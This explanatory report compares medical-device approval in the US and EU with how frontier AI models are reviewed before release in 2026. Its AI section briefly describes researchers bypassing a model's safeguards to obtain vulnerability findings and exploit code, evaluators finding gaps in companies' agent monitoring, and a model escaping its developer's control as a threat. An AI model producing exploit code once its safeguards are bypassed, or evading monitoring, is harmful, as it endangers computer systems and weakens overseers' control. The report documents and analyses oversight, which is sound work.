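He tested this by comparing the effects on older and newer device types, measuring age from the first patent, clinical study or FDA submission. To allow for differences in use, he looked at the share of adverse event reports that were serious. After a move from Class III to Class II, that share tended to rise for device types less than about 30 years old and fall for older ones. For moves from Class II to Class I, the turning point was about 63 years.

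By these measures, more than 80% of current Class III device types are old enough to move to Class II. But the 30-year figure comes from only 25 device types, and Rogers used an AI model to date many of the devices now in use, so the turning point could easily be off by ten years. Old device types can also still depend on careful testing of each new version, as heart valves do.

In some cases, strict review produced the knowledge that later made it unnecessary. FDA moved soft contact lenses to Class II mainly because of evidence, much of it not public, from a decade of PMA applications. If FDA had started with lighter rules, it might have taken longer to learn that they were enough.

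### Review as a source of confidence

Stricter review might instead increase investment. Rogers cites a 2010 article by Daniel Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff, who argue that approval gives buyers confidence, which creates demand and so attracts firms.

Suppose half the devices of a new type work and are worth $10,000 each to a hospital, while the other half are worthless. The hospital can't tell which are which, so it will pay at most $5,000 for one. If a working device costs $6,000 to make, an honest company stays out of the market. Now suppose a review costing $2,000 per device keeps out the worthless ones. The hospital will then pay up to $10,000, and the honest company can enter the market because its total cost is $8,000 per device.

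But if 90% of the devices had worked anyway, the hospital would have paid $9,000 for each one without the review. The company could then have earned $3,000 per device, compared with only $2,000 after the review. Review therefore encourages investment when buyers have good reason to distrust new products and no cheaper way to judge them.

Grennan and Town's stent data fit this theory, since European doctors used stents more as results from American trials came in. Rogers's data seem to contradict it. After FDA stopped requiring PMA, many more firms entered, especially inexperienced ones with no reputation of their own. If buyers' confidence had depended on PMA, demand should have fallen and fewer firms should have entered.

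However, the devices that Rogers studied were mostly familiar, and those that moved to Class II still needed FDA clearance. People who had worn soft contact lenses for years did not need a new clinical trial to know that the lenses worked. Carpenter and his colleagues' argument is more plausible for first-of-their-kind devices, which few doctors have used and which Stern found waited longest.

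## What happened when Europe tightened its rules?

After the MDR took effect in May 2021, getting a device approved in Europe took longer and cost more, and many companies said they would launch in the United States first. Part of the delay came from the higher standard of evidence, and part came from a shortage of notified bodies, which had to re-examine old devices as well as review new ones. There is much less evidence on whether patients became safer than on the delays and costs.

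### Why Europe changed course

For several years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone that its notified body had approved. The implants harmed thousands of women worldwide, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). By late 2011, journalists and politicians were questioning the whole European system.

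Other devices had hurt patients without any fraud. The Commission names certain hip replacements in which metal rubbed against metal, and surgical meshes used in gynaecology and urology. It blames several weaknesses, including too little clinical data on some devices, too little reporting by manufacturers after the sale, and poor coordination between countries.

PIP and the metal hips called for different remedies. A clinical trial of the implant that PIP had described to its notified body would have tested the right silicone and missed the fraud. Somebody had to check what the factory was using. Longer trials or better follow-up might have exposed the problems with the hips and meshes sooner. American rules had not kept the meshes off the market either, and FDA published an update on their safety in July 2011.

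The Commission also found that EU countries differed in how they chose and monitored notified bodies, and that this left patients unevenly protected. Competition for manufacturers' fees probably made this worse. A manufacturer could choose any of around 80 notified bodies, and a certificate from the most lenient was as valid as one from the strictest, so a body that asked for more evidence than its competitors risked losing clients. Patients and doctors could not easily see which bodies were lenient, because the evidence was confidential and the European device database was closed to the public.

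### What the MDR requires

The MDR kept the CE mark and the notified bodies but required more evidence. Makers of class III devices and implants generally have to run a clinical study of the device itself. Under the directives, many had relied on published results for a similar device. They can now use results for a competitor's device only if the competitor has signed a contract giving them access to its technical files, and few competitors would want to sign one.

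Notified bodies must inspect factories unannounced at least once every five years, the kind of check that might have caught PIP. Companies must publish a summary of the clinical evidence for class III devices and implants. For certain high-risk devices, a panel of outside experts also gives an opinion on the notified body's assessment of that evidence.

The notified bodies had to apply for designation again, under stricter requirements. Experts from the Commission and other EU countries help assess each one, so a lenient national authority can no longer approve a weak body on its own.

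All of this also applied to devices already on sale. Their old certificates would expire, and each device would need a new one under the new rules. Some devices moved to a higher risk class. In a survey for the Commission by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, 152 manufacturers expected about 15% of their older devices to need a notified body for the first time.

### Why the deadlines kept moving

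The EU had planned to apply the MDR from May 2020 but postponed it by a year because of Covid-19. Even with the extra year, few notified bodies were ready. There were 18 designated under the MDR in 2020 and 25 in 2021, according to *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' association.

In April 2022, almost a year after the MDR took effect, manufacturers still held 25,034 valid certificates under the old directives. Notified bodies had issued 1,069 under the MDR. At the time, the old certificates were due to expire by May 2024.

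The table gives running totals from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which collects figures from the notified bodies.

| | MDR applications so far | MDR certificates so far |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 2,721 | 340 |
| April 2022 | 6,188 | 1,069 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
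| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 |

In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class. Without the extension, hospitals would probably have lost many devices. By June 2024, notified bodies had issued 8,900 MDR certificates, barely a third of the number of old certificates two years earlier. Some old certificates needed no replacement because companies had dropped the product or could cover several products with one new certificate, but those cases are unlikely to account for the other two-thirds.

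The extension also postponed whatever safety benefit the MDR might bring. The EU adopted the law in April 2017, so some devices may stay on sale for more than 11 years afterwards without meeting its standard of evidence. Because the extension gave more time to companies that had waited, those that had paid to comply early gained little by doing so. A company that expects another extension has a good reason to wait again.

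The notified bodies did speed up, issuing about 3,600 certificates in the year to October 2023 and about 7,000 in the year to October 2025. By February 2026, 52 of them were designated under the MDR, but that count overstates the size of the system. According to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), half of its 41 designated members had issued no more than 68 certificates each by the end of 2025, including certificates for diagnostic tests, which come under a separate regulation.

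The table shows over 15,000 more applications than certificates, but not all of that difference is a backlog. By February 2026, 9,724 of the applications were to change a certificate the company already had. Companies had also withdrawn some applications, and one application can lead to several certificates.

### How long certification takes

In February 2026, getting a certificate typically took more than a year. Among notified bodies that had certified both a company's quality system and a product, 51% said it usually took 13 to 18 months after signing a contract with the company, and another 41% said it took longer. These times don't include preparing the application, which takes 6 to 12 months for 44% of the manufacturers in the Austrian survey.

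In figures for October 2025, 54% of manufacturers said that certification of a quality system and product took more than 18 months, compared with 36% of notified bodies. Manufacturers with bad experiences may have been keener to answer. But each notified body gave one answer, however many clients it had, so a slow body with hundreds of clients counted no more than a fast one with ten.

Under the old directives, European review took about 3.4 months, according to the 11 companies that BCG surveyed in 2012. The two figures may not measure from exactly the same starting point, but the difference is too big for that to explain. European review now takes about as long as, or longer than, the 13.1 months that PMA review averaged in 2011. The European figures also cover medium-risk devices, many of which could go through the quicker 510(k) route in the United States.

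### Where companies launch now

Surveys of companies consistently find that Europe has become less attractive as the first place to launch a device. The size of the decline varies between surveys, most of which come from organisations with an interest in the result.

A project by BCG and UCLA Biodesign, a university programme for medical innovation, found that 89% of firms would put American approval first. UCLA surveyed more than 100 senior executives about 105 products approved between 2010 and 2021. Among companies with a CE mark, 23% said they would seek approval in Japan and China before the EU.

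These were plans, made within about a year of the MDR taking effect. BCG gives no earlier figure, so some of the 89% may already have put the United States first. BCG also mentions Brexit and pressure on prices as reasons to avoid Europe, and says FDA had become better at handling digital products. Such an improvement could have drawn companies to the United States even if Europe had kept its old rules.

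In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the trade association of European device makers, about half of the respondents said they were giving the EU lower priority for first approval of new devices, or planned to (MedTech Europe, 2022). The association surveyed 138 device makers in 2024. The share choosing the EU for their first launch had dropped by 33% among large companies and 19% among small and medium-sized ones, according to *New report reveals ongoing industry challenges around EU’s IVDR and MDR compliance* (Law, 2025).

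It is unclear whether these are percentages or percentage points. If 60% of large companies had once launched first in the EU, a drop of 33% would leave 40%, while a drop of 33 points would leave 27%. Large companies shifted more even though regulation usually weighs more heavily on small ones, perhaps because large companies already sell in many countries and can easily change where they launch first. A small European firm may have nowhere else to start.

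The industry organisations BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH surveyed 245 manufacturers, most of them German, for *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746) on innovation* (2025). Of these, 40% said the MDR and the parallel regulation for diagnostic tests had led them to stop launching innovations in the EU. More than half of that group, or at least a fifth of all the companies, launched them elsewhere instead, most often in the United States. The rest, up to a fifth of all the companies, may have launched none.

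Of the 245 manufacturers surveyed, 53% had cut research projects over the past five years because of the new rules, and 22% had applied for fewer patents, while 4% had applied for more. Still, almost 70% had kept their research in the EU.

The four organisations say they ran the survey to gather evidence for revising the rules. A company that had adapted without much trouble had little reason to fill it in. They conclude that the regulations have failed to achieve their goals, including those on safety. But their survey covered research, launches, patents, factories, supply chains and devices for rare diseases, none of which shows whether patients are safer.

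Selection like this could easily turn a 20% problem into a 40% one, but it is unlikely to have produced the whole shift. Approval takes more than a year by the notified bodies' own figures, and a company choosing where to launch has good reason to consider that delay.

The proper way to find out whether the old approval lag has reversed would be to compare American and European approval dates for the same devices, as Hwang and colleagues did for older devices. None of these surveys does that, but BCG's older figures give some idea. For high-risk devices, about 17 months of Europe's lead came from faster review and about 26 from earlier applications. The longer reviews under the MDR would remove most or all of the 17 months, but not the 26 unless European trials before filing had also become about as long as American ones.

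Devices that took the 510(k) route used to reach the two markets about a month apart. An extra year of European review would put Europe well behind, so the US lag has probably reversed for many moderate-risk devices. For the riskiest ones, it may only have shrunk. A company could also start in the United States even if Europe were still quicker, because European waits have become harder to predict.

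### Devices withdrawn from Europe

Companies have also stopped selling some older devices in Europe. Of the 152 manufacturers in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey, 73 (48%) had done so since 2021. They could give several reasons:

| Reason for withdrawing devices | Companies (of 73) |
|---|---|
| Revenue did not justify the cost of approval under the MDR | 46 |
| Low sales | 37 |
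| Low profitability | 19 |
| Replacement by a newer product | 16 |
| End of the product's life cycle | 14 |
| Recall or safety concern | 1 |

Some of these devices would have disappeared anyway, since companies regularly replace old products. But 46 of the 73 named the cost of approval as a main reason, which is believable given how large that cost is. The median manufacturer paid €100,000 for a first product certificate, including notified body fees, for which the median was €50,000. Keeping the certificate valid cost another €30,000 a year. If the initial €100,000 is spread over five years, the total is about €50,000 a year, so a device that brings in less profit than this is not worth certifying by itself. A device used on a few dozen patients a year may well bring in less, however safe it is.

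One company had stopped selling screws and plates that hold bones together and then dissolve in the body. It did not have enough clinical data for every combination of patient and operation, and said that studies to get the data would cost too much for what the products earned. Without those studies, nobody can tell whether doctors lost a useful implant or patients were spared one that worked badly for some of them.

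Tighter rules should affect devices for rare diseases most, because few patients share the cost. In the survey by the four industry organisations, 14 of the 22 companies that made such devices (64%) had withdrawn some because of the new rules. In the Austrian survey, only 5 of the 73 companies that had withdrawn devices (7%) said that rare-disease or niche products were among them. The two percentages give very different impressions but are compatible, because the first covers only companies that make rare-disease devices, and few companies do.

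The consultancy EY conducted a larger study for the Commission in 2023 and 2024, with an online survey of 470 respondents. RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026) quotes the study as finding that 57% of respondents had reduced their range of devices and 24% had stopped producing devices for the EU market because of the regulations. The article's summary gives the second figure as 17%, but the quoted figure is more reliable.

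RAPS also reports that 69% of large companies had cut their product range, compared with 13% of small and medium-sized ones. If these figures were calculated on the same basis as the 57%, nearly four-fifths of the respondents were large companies, though small and medium-sized ones make up about 90% of the industry. A large company with hundreds of products is also more likely to have dropped at least one. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to the share of devices withdrawn.

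The Austrian survey also has weaknesses. Industry associations helped distribute it, nobody knows how many companies saw it, and the companies that answered accounted for only about 4% of all MDR applications and certificates. It is better evidence of why companies withdraw devices than of how many do.

### Are patients safer?

None of these surveys or certificate counts measures whether patients are safer under the MDR. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports that the Commission's evaluation found benefits for patients starting to appear. The improvements it describes are stricter supervision of notified bodies, stricter assessments and more clinical evidence. These changes to the system could well make devices safer, but they are not themselves improvements in patients' health.

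In the same proposal, the Commission writes that flaws in the rules harm patient safety by reducing the supply of devices and hindering innovation. Both claims could be right, because the same rules could protect patients from a dangerous implant and harm them by leaving a surgeon without an instrument that worked. Recall statistics might eventually reflect the protection, but they would never show the harm from losing a working instrument.

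The effect on recalls is also too early to judge. Many devices are still sold under their old certificates, so figures from after 2021 mix devices that passed the new review with devices that did not. The MDR also requires more reporting of problems, so reports could rise even if devices became safer. A fairer test would compare similar devices of the same age with and without an MDR certificate, though the results could still be skewed if companies put their best-documented products through review first.

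The MDR might still have been worthwhile if it had produced better evidence for doctors, as American stent trials did. But the costs in the Austrian survey suggest that many companies did not run new trials. Among 19 manufacturers, the median cost of preparing the clinical evaluation for a class III device was €50,000. Grennan and Town assumed that a stent trial cost $1.6 million a month, so €50,000 would pay for about a day. Some companies may have counted only the cost of writing up the evidence. The researchers also excluded answers above €1 million, which would have removed the most expensive trials, but the highest answer they kept was €300,000.

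If most of the extra time went on assembling and checking documents, doctors learned much less from the European delay than they had from the American stent trials, because they learn nothing about a device during the months its file waits for a reviewer.

The evidence that does exist is also still hard to see. BioMed Alliance, a group of European medical societies, agrees in its *Review of the EU medical device regulations* (2025) that the old directives needed reform, but complains that devices are disappearing from the market and that there is too little openness about clinical evidence. This lack of openness was one of the reasons for the reform. The new European database, meant to make more information public, has also been delayed.

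### A higher standard or too few reviewers?

Some of the problems that arose after 2021 came from a shortage of reviewers, while the stricter rules would have caused others even with plenty of reviewers. People often blame the stricter rules for all of them.

The shortage was clearest at the beginning. In 2022, according to MedTech Europe, at least 15%, and perhaps 30%, of small and medium-sized companies had no access to a notified body designated under the MDR, so they could not even join a queue for review. By October 2025, 90% of the manufacturers in the Austrian survey had a contract with a notified body for at least some of their devices, up from 67% in 2023, and only one of those without a contract said it was still looking. Different companies answered in the two years, but such a large change is probably real.

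The law itself had created much of the demand for reviews. Manufacturers in the Austrian survey had made 1,319 MDR applications, of which 123 (9%) covered new devices and 779 (59%) were for changes to existing certificates. Of the nearly 50,000 devices on their MDR certificates, counted by catalogue number, 6% were new and 16 devices were truly novel. Notified bodies therefore spent most of their effort on products that doctors were already using. Some of those products deserved another look, as the metal hips had shown. But the EU could have applied the new rules first to new devices and the riskiest old ones, and delayed them for low-risk products with a long safety record until there were enough reviewers.

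Companies also caused delays. In February 2026, 38 of the 52 notified bodies said that no more than half of the applications they received had complete paperwork. Missing documents take up reviewers' time and lengthen the wait for other applicants. Companies may have been careless or unsure what to send. More than a fifth of the respondents to MedTech Europe's 2022 survey blamed delays on new or revised official guidance. This fits Stern's finding that the FDA's reviews became faster once it had published guidance.

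Notified bodies rarely refuse an application for lack of staff. By February 2026 they had refused 989 applications, about 3% of the total, and cited insufficient resources in only 30 cases. The most common reason was that the body was not authorised to assess that type of device. These figures understate the shortage because they leave out companies that a busy notified body discouraged from applying, and because an overloaded body can take longer over an application instead of refusing it.

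More reviewers would do little for the companies that withdrew devices because approval cost more than the devices earned. Those companies would still have to produce clinical data and pay for somebody to examine it, and these expenses come mainly from the higher standard. Competition among more notified bodies might lower the fees, but without good supervision it might also tempt them again to win clients by being lenient.

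It is harder to tell how much of the waiting time is due to the standard and how much to the backlog. The number of notified bodies roughly doubled between 2021 and 2026, but certification still usually took more than a year. A proper review may take that long, or the backlog may have grown as fast as the number of reviewers. The cause should become clearer after 2028, when the old certificates have expired. If reviews still take 18 months with no backlog, the standard is responsible.

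Doctors who support the MDR tend to criticize how it works in practice more than its aims. EANM's *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) gives the view of Europe's nuclear medicine specialists, who use devices such as body scanners and radiation software. They credit the MDR with improving safety and trust, but ask for more capacity at notified bodies, clearer guidance, and a lighter burden on small firms and on hospitals that develop their own devices. They are not neutral, because they want new devices, but they would also have to treat the patients if a device went wrong.

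### The attempt to simplify the rules

By late 2024, the European Parliament and nine EU governments were calling for changes. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the MDR and the regulation on diagnostic tests. The Commission said compliance costs were high and often out of proportion to the risk, and that the repeated extensions were a short-term solution that could not fix the underlying problems.

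The proposal would keep notified bodies and would not create a European version of FDA. Experts from the Commission and other countries would take a larger part in supervising the notified bodies, and the panels of medical experts would give more advice. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs, would help national authorities to coordinate. Marcelo Trevino, a regulatory expert, lists the changes that have attracted most attention in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*:

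- no fixed requirement to renew certificates every five years
- more predictable deadlines for notified bodies
- a special route for breakthrough devices
- lower risk classes for some products

Ending the five-year renewals would free reviewers without reducing the evidence that a new device needs. It would be timely because notified bodies have begun renewing MDR certificates while still working through the old ones. In the Austrian survey, 22 of the 87 manufacturers with MDR certificates had already had one renewed. But a renewal gives someone outside the company a reason to look at how a device has performed, so postmarket surveillance would matter more without renewals. Moving products to a lower class, by contrast, lowers the standard itself. Rogers's American results suggest that this can be fairly safe for familiar, lower-risk devices, but they provide little evidence about novel implants.

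The Parliament's public health committee has since proposed changes but kept most of the Commission's plan, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. National governments, which share lawmaking with Parliament through the Council of the EU, agreed on their position on 8 December.

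The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, objected to the governments' position the same day. It welcomed some of the changes but warned that fewer independent checks, and lower safety requirements for AI in medical devices, would leave gaps in patients' protection. Its members earn money from checks, so they have a financial reason to oppose cutting them. But the alternative it suggested would also cost them some business, because manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety would face less testing and pay lower fees.

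That would direct reviewers' time to the companies that most need watching, but only if a good record means good products. European data on how devices perform after sale are still patchy, and a company can have a clean record because nobody has looked closely. PIP deceived its notified body for years and might have qualified for lighter checks during that time.

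## How are frontier AI models reviewed before release, and how much delay has this caused?

As of December 2026, neither US nor EU law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The US government tests models when developers agree to it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mainly require companies to publish how they manage risk, and the EU requires testing. Even so, the US government held up two American models in the summer of 2026. One went offline for 19 days just after its release, and the other reached the public about two weeks after a limited preview.

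### The federal order and its secret framework

The federal rules come from the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above the threshold. Because the threshold concerns only cyber abilities, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

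Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The order puts the 30 days before the trusted partners get the model, and they get it before the public does, so a developer that followed every step could wait longer than 30 days to launch. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as the period before public release.

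The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. According to Just Security, a site on law and security policy, the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to create one lawfully. But the order does not stop agencies from using powers they already have, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one on Anthropic.

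The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, Fortune (2026) reports. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. It leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) from the Japanese technology news site クラウド Watch.

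### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

SB 53 leaves most decisions about testing to the companies. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, this is because companies have much of the expertise and AI changes so fast that a detailed rule could soon be a bad one. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies ways to check it. The evidence should then help lawmakers write better rules. One of the report's 13 writers has since joined Anthropic, which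 has to comply with the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the law covers.

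Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A company can release several models between audits, so an annual audit is not a check on each model.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The public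 sees little of this because most of the required documentation goes to the Commission.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine a company that ignored these duties. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to a blog post by Enterprise DNA, a training company. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Unlike a pacemaker, a frontier model needs no certificate before it goes on sale in Europe. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can then tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers soon after a launch, but the developer does not have to wait for its response before launching.

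| Rule | Test and publish | Let outsiders test | Wait for permission | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | No | Voluntary | No | Not under the order |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Yes | Annual audit from 2028 | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Must test, but publishes little | If the Commission asks | No | Yes, by ordering a restriction or withdrawal |

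### How Claude Fable went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. It gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that both models were subject to export controls, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The controls barred every foreign national from using the models, even inside the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

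The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

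If those tests were sound, the shutdown denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government did not put forward a detailed case of its own. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm also describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

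Before Fable came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also wrongly blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding than before, which makes Fable slightly less useful. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the shutdown probably achieved little.

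The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirms the return, though its headline suggests a shorter gap.

Fable had already been on sale for three days, so its shutdown was more like a device recall than a delay in premarket review. But it led Anthropic to promise the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad launch.

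### How GPT-5.6 came out in stages

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the offices cited security concerns and that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The administration was still working out how to test new models.

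OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that the company planned to start with 20 partners and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting access at the government's request and that this should not become the normal way to release models. It objected that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems from attack.

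CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that the model would launch publicly on 9 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Axios mentions the tests and meetings but doesn't mention any changes to the model.

The preview lasted 13 days, but the government may have caused a shorter or longer delay than that. OpenAI had not announced an earlier date for a public launch. It also said it was phasing the release because benchmark tests could not capture every way people might use the model, so some of the 13 days may have been its own choice.

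A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, nevertheless calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". It argues that companies now expect retaliation if they refuse the voluntary tests, and that they have no published standard to meet and no formal way to appeal. Cato also opposes FDA-style approval of AI, but considers the current arrangement worse in some ways because the FDA must at least follow an established process.

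When the request came, OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best model off the market without warning. Refusing would therefore have looked risky, although nobody has shown that the White House threatened OpenAI.

These two cases are a poor guide to how long reviews usually take, because both happened within a month, before the framework existed, while officials were improvising. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot easily tell which later models the government reviewed or how long their developers waited.

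### AI products that reached Europe late

Some AI products have also reached Europeans months after they reached Americans. No one seems to have counted them systematically, as Hwang and colleagues did for medical devices, so the evidence consists of individual cases. In three well-known cases, the reasons for the delay involved privacy or competition law.

- Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the US and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU that July. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had said that Google had not given it enough information about privacy.
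- Meta introduced its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in September 2023 and in the EU in March 2025. In between, the Irish regulator had asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' posts.
- Apple brought its Apple Intelligence features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to EU iPhones about five months later. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that makes the largest technology companies open some of their products to competitors.

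Apple's explanation is plausible because Mac users in the EU could use the features from October 2024, and the Digital Markets Act does not apply to the Mac's operating system. But Apple was campaigning against the law, so it also had a motive to blame it.

All three products had arrived before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they show that European regulation can delay AI products, but not how much delay the AI Act causes. The US government can also delay Europeans' access to AI models. In the Fable shutdown, they lost access because of an American order.

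### Who does the testing

CAISI tests models for the US government, which funds it, but depends on developers for access to the models. Some developers also supply resources. Anthropic, for example, has promised to provide computing power for the government's tests and research, and staff to work alongside its evaluators.

CAISI's political independence is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, were informally answering to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. White House offices had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so White House officials could end up influencing both the tests and the decision on how to act on the results.

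Private evaluators have recently gained much closer access. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, now has six staff with employee-like access at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under these agreements, the evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Neither announcement gives the evaluators a way to stop a model's release.

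METR has used its freedom to criticise both companies. In October it published gaps it had helped find in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. It also reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but some examples redacted from the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a narrow redaction can therefore hide reasons for concern from the public.

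METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. This would be hard to copy if the law required audits of every large developer, because someone would have to pay many more auditors. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) compares private AI testers to credit rating agencies, which banks paid to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Many bad securities got top grades. Europe's notified bodies had a similar conflict of interest. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation with a long history of testing how products fail.

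### Proposals for stricter review

Several proposals in Washington would go further than current law. Senate majority leader John Thune, a Republican, is negotiating a draft bill with senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned about the bill from people close to the talks. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

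As of mid-September, the senators had published no text and had not decided how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. The draft would also override state AI laws, so a weak final version could leave less oversight than there is now.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House in July. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and report incidents. The very largest would also have to hire private verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety practices continually. These assessments would extend something like Illinois's audits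 to the whole country.

Anthropic has presented lawmakers with its own draft bill, according to a Politico story summarised in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

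The judge could do so only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would stop other federal agencies from suspending a model under this framework. The draft would probably delay few releases, because a company could launch a model without waiting for an assessment, and the burden of proof for stopping it would be on the government rather than on the company, as it is under PMA.

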